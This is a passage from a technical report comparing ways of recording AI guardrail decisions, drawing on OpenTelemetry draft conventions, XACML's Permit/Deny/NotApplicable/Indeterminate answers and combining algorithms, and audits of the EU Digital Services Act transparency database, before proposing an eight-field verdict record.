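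Nick-heo-eg (2026) turned this into a draft in January. It added four optional fields to the existing record for evaluation results: the stage of the decision, the option chosen, whether the system had evaluated alternatives, and whether a person was involved. The draft leaves outcomes as free text, so companies can describe cases that nobody anticipated. But one company could write "blocked", another "denied" and a third "not executed", and anyone combining their logs would have to map these terms to each other. In late January 2026 the draft was awaiting the maintainers' approval, and it does not appear in Wang's August overview.

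The other rival, *Agent threat detection semantic conventions*, uses a fixed list of decisions: allow, block, warn and ask. "Ask" means a person has to approve the action. The draft also records the rule that matched, the version of the rule set and a severity from "low" to "critical". Its stated aim is to let a company answer questions such as how many high-severity blocks it had in a week across all its security products.

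With shared fields, that number would be easy to calculate but still hard to interpret. The draft standardises how products report a severity but not how they choose it, and it acknowledges that different rule sets may give inconsistent severities. If one product rated every suspicious web address "high" and another used "high" only for stolen passwords, the weekly total would depend mostly on which product handled more traffic.

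The draft requires guardrails that only monitor to record "allow", because that is what happened, and to report the problem through the matched rule and its severity. Suppose a guardrail on trial checks 1,000 tool calls and finds 40 it would have stopped. Under this rule, its log shows 1,000 "allow" decisions, 40 of them with a matched rule. If it recorded its intended decisions instead, the log would show 40 denials. Either method works if everyone uses it, but adding up blocks across logs that use different methods would give a meaningless total.

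The GitHub user eeee2345 submitted this draft OpenTelemetry Enhancement Proposal (*OTEP*) on 16 May 2026. They closed it the same day, after a maintainer explained that the project doesn't generally use such proposals for naming conventions and suggested continuing the discussion in the generative AI repository. Another reviewer asked for the names of particular rule sets to be removed so that the standard wouldn't seem to favour one. The draft was therefore closed for procedural reasons, and nobody in the discussion rejected the four actions.

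The table compares the two fixed lists with ai-tool-guard's.

| What happened | Five-decision draft | Threat-detection draft | ai-tool-guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The content went through | allow | allow | allow |
| The product stopped it | deny | block | deny |
| The product changed it, for example by masking a name | modify | – | – |
| It went through with a warning | warn | warn | – |
| It is waiting for a person's approval | – | ask | require-approval |
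| A rule matched, but the guardrail was only monitoring | audit, probably | allow, with the matched rule | – |
| The check failed | – | – | – |
| The guardrail doesn't cover this type of harm | – | – | – |

None of the lists contains "escalate". "Ask" is the closest, but it covers only a pause for approval before an action. It would not cover a reviewer's later check of a reply the user has already received, a report to the police, or a second automated check. Omitting "escalate" is probably sensible because it has so many meanings, but the drafts offer little to replace it. They describe what happened to the content and mostly leave out who was told.

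The threat-detection draft describes finer actions, such as "redacted" and "rewritten", as a rejected option, because vendors could use a longer list in different ways. That concern is reasonable, but vendors could also use the shorter list differently. When a guardrail masks a customer's name, one vendor might report "allow" because the message was sent, while another might report "block" because the name was removed.

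### Four answers instead of two

The last two rows of the table are empty, although failed checks and gaps in coverage are where a two-value format does the most damage. Access-control systems, which decide whether someone may open a file or approve a payment, have to deal with the same cases. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a standard for writing such rules, allows four answers:

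- **Permit:** a policy allows the request.
- **Deny:** a policy forbids it.
- **NotApplicable:** no policy matches the request.
- **Indeterminate:** the system could not decide, for example because of an error or missing information.

The standard warns against treating NotApplicable as Permit, which many web servers do. A web address can be written in several equivalent ways, so a rule that forbids access to one spelling may not match another. The system would then return NotApplicable, and a server that treats this as Permit would serve the page. OASIS recommends adding a policy that denies any request the other policies don't cover.

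XACML also separates the component that makes a decision from the one that enforces it. The decision can come with an obligation, an instruction that the enforcing component should carry out, such as notifying someone. A similar arrangement would let guardrails keep a short list of decisions and put masking or notification in a separate field. But XACML returns no obligations when the decision is Indeterminate or NotApplicable, so a guardrail that followed the same rule could not use one to alert an engineer when a check fails.

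OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a committee draft published in February, keeps all four answers but removes XACML's dependence on the XML file format.

### An email with a failed check

Suppose a company's AI agent wants to email a spreadsheet to a supplier, and three checks run first:

1. A business-rules check confirms that the supplier is on the approved list and returns Permit.
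2. A personal-data guardrail, which can only forbid things, times out and returns Indeterminate.
3. A prompt-injection detector, which checks only incoming text, returns NotApplicable.

A product that recorded only "safe" or "unsafe", and let content through after a timeout, would record three "safe" verdicts and send the email, even though the spreadsheet had never been checked for personal data.

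XACML's "deny-overrides" algorithm gives a different result. It would return Deny if any check had, but none did. XACML also records which decisions a failed check could have returned, and this one might have returned Deny. Since another check returned Permit, the correct decision could be either, so the combined result is Indeterminate. If the email software sends only what has a clear Permit, which XACML calls "deny-biased", the email stays unsent until the check runs again or a person reviews it.

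The protection depends on the combining rule as well as the four answers. The same three answers give different results under XACML's other algorithms.

| Algorithm | Result for the email |
|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Indeterminate |
| Permit-overrides | Permit |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit |
| Permit-unless-deny | Permit |
| First-applicable | Indeterminate if the personal-data check comes before the business rules, otherwise Permit |

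"Deny-unless-permit" needs only one Permit, which the supplier's place on the approved list provides. The name sounds stricter than that, so a developer who chose an algorithm by its name could easily pick the wrong one. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson argue that people misinterpreted XACML's rules because they were described in English paragraphs, and they rewrote the rules in formal notation. The 2017 version of XACML makes the pseudocode for its combining algorithms binding and treats the English description as an explanation.

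Even deny-overrides doesn't protect against a gap in coverage. Suppose the personal-data guardrail had returned NotApplicable instead of timing out, because it cannot read spreadsheets. Deny-overrides would ignore that result and allow the email because the business rules returned Permit. To prevent this, the company would have to require a completed check for personal data before any file is sent.

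Another difficulty in applying XACML to guardrails is that most guardrails resemble an XACML rule that can only deny. Such a rule returns NotApplicable both when it doesn't cover a request and when it checks the request and finds nothing wrong. This does little harm in access control, where some other rule has to grant permission. But a product that screens messages often has no such rule and lets through whatever its guardrails don't stop, so it needs to tell the two cases apart.

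### A vocabulary required by law

The European Union has tested a compulsory vocabulary for moderation decisions. Under its Digital Services Act, online platforms must explain to users why they restricted a post or an account. All but the smallest platforms must also send a copy of each explanation to a public database, which the European Commission has run since September 2023. The database's form has separate fields for the type of content, the legal or contractual ground, the restriction, and the use of automation in finding the content and in deciding what to do. These fields come close to separating detection, judgement and action, although the form covers posts on platforms, not chatbots' replies.

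Drolsbach and Pröllochs, in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, analysed 156 million of these statements from a two-month period. TikTok reported over 350 times as many decisions per user as X. Most decisions across the platforms involved automation, but X reported using none. One of the main reasons platforms gave was that content fell outside the "scope of the platform's service", which doesn't specify what was wrong with it.

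TikTok may really remove far more than X, so these differences do not prove that the platforms read the form differently. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci provide more direct evidence in *The DSA's Transparency Database*. They compared 353 million records that eight large social networks submitted in the database's first 100 days with the networks' own transparency reports. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. The researchers also found that the platforms only partly followed the database's structure, and that the structure did not fully suit what platforms had to report. Both the form and the companies contributed to the problem, as with NCMEC's "Generative AI" box.

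Platforms used to choose their own format for their transparency reports, so researchers had to match each platform's categories to the database's. Since 1 July 2025, the Commission has required platforms to collect data for these reports using common templates, and it has aligned the database's categories with the templates. Contradictions between a platform's report and its database entries should now be easier to find.

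The templates leave some questions of meaning open. They keep a general category for other breaches of a platform's terms, which can be as uninformative as "scope of service" was. Platforms also still have to decide how to describe a removal that software recommends and an employee approves within seconds, which some might call partly automated and others human. Both audits used data from 2023, so they cannot show whether platforms now classify decisions more consistently.

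The law got competing companies to publish their decisions in one format, which voluntary standards have not done. The shared format made the inconsistencies visible, but finding them took an outside comparison because each entry was valid under the form's own rules.

### A minimal verdict record

The drafts, XACML and the European database together suggest a record with eight fields. The last column shows this record for the pharmacy chatbot from the start of this report, where a customer asks how many sleeping pills would be dangerous.

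| Field | Possible values | Pharmacy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Item checked | User's message, reply, tool call | User's message |
| Status of the check | Completed, not covered, failed | Completed |
| Finding | The guardrail's original label and category, with confidence and severity kept separate | "Self-harm", confidence 0.62, no severity given |
| Judgement | No rule applies, unclear, a rule applies | A rule applies |
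| Mode | Enforced, monitored | Enforced |
| Action | Allowed, changed, paused, blocked, unknown | Blocked the drafted answer |
| Routing | Nobody, second guardrail, human reviewer, account team, outside body, unknown | Human reviewer (the pharmacist on duty) |
| Versions | Guardrail, policy and threshold | Version of each, with a threshold of 0.5 |

The status field comes from XACML, with "completed" added to distinguish a clean result from a gap in coverage. The judgement field renames the reviewers' pass, review and fail scale, because "review" could be mistaken for a place in a reviewer's queue. The mode field addresses the reviewers' second objection. A product with several guardrails would need one record for each, but only one final action. The software that delivers or stops the message should fill in that action.

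The hospital's poisons unit would record the same finding but a different judgement, action and routing. The organisation still testing the guardrail would record "monitored" and "allowed". Readers could tell the three cases apart from these records.

The record would also prevent several of the misreadings described earlier:

- Software could not count a timeout, or a detector that looks for something else, as a vote for "safe".
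- Someone reading Bedrock's trial logs would see at once that the guardrail was only monitoring.
- If Model Armor returned a verdict to block and the calling service ignored it, the judgement would be "a rule applies" and the action "allowed", which would expose the faulty integration.
- A team could tell whether a sudden fall in flags followed a new policy or threshold.
- "Escalated" would have to become a named destination, so a second automated check could not pass for a report to the police.

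A shared vocabulary for decisions would not make the findings comparable. Companies would still define categories such as "harassment" differently, and their guardrails' confidence scores would not share one scale. Policy versions show which policy a company used, but a recipient who cannot read that policy learns only that it changed. More fields for decisions won't solve these problems, which concern harm taxonomies and calibration.

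The record also would not show that a verdict was wrong or an entry was false. A developer could copy Microsoft's example and set the action to "allowed" before the check runs, or fill in a severity that the guardrail never reported. A company can reduce this risk by sending test messages with known outcomes through the whole product and comparing the log with what the test user received.

A blank field can mean either "no" or "not filled in", as with the "viewed" box on CyberTipline reports. Each field should therefore have an explicit value for "unknown" or "not given", and software should reject records with blanks. Developers under time pressure may then choose "unknown" for everything, but recipients would at least see how little the sender knew.

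The routing field also creates a privacy risk. A log entry showing that a company reported someone to an outside body is sensitive, and more people usually have access to monitoring data than to case files. OpenTelemetry already leaves the text of prompts and replies out of its records unless a developer opts in, as Holloran explains. A company could similarly keep the destination in a restricted system and include in the monitoring data only that the case went to someone.
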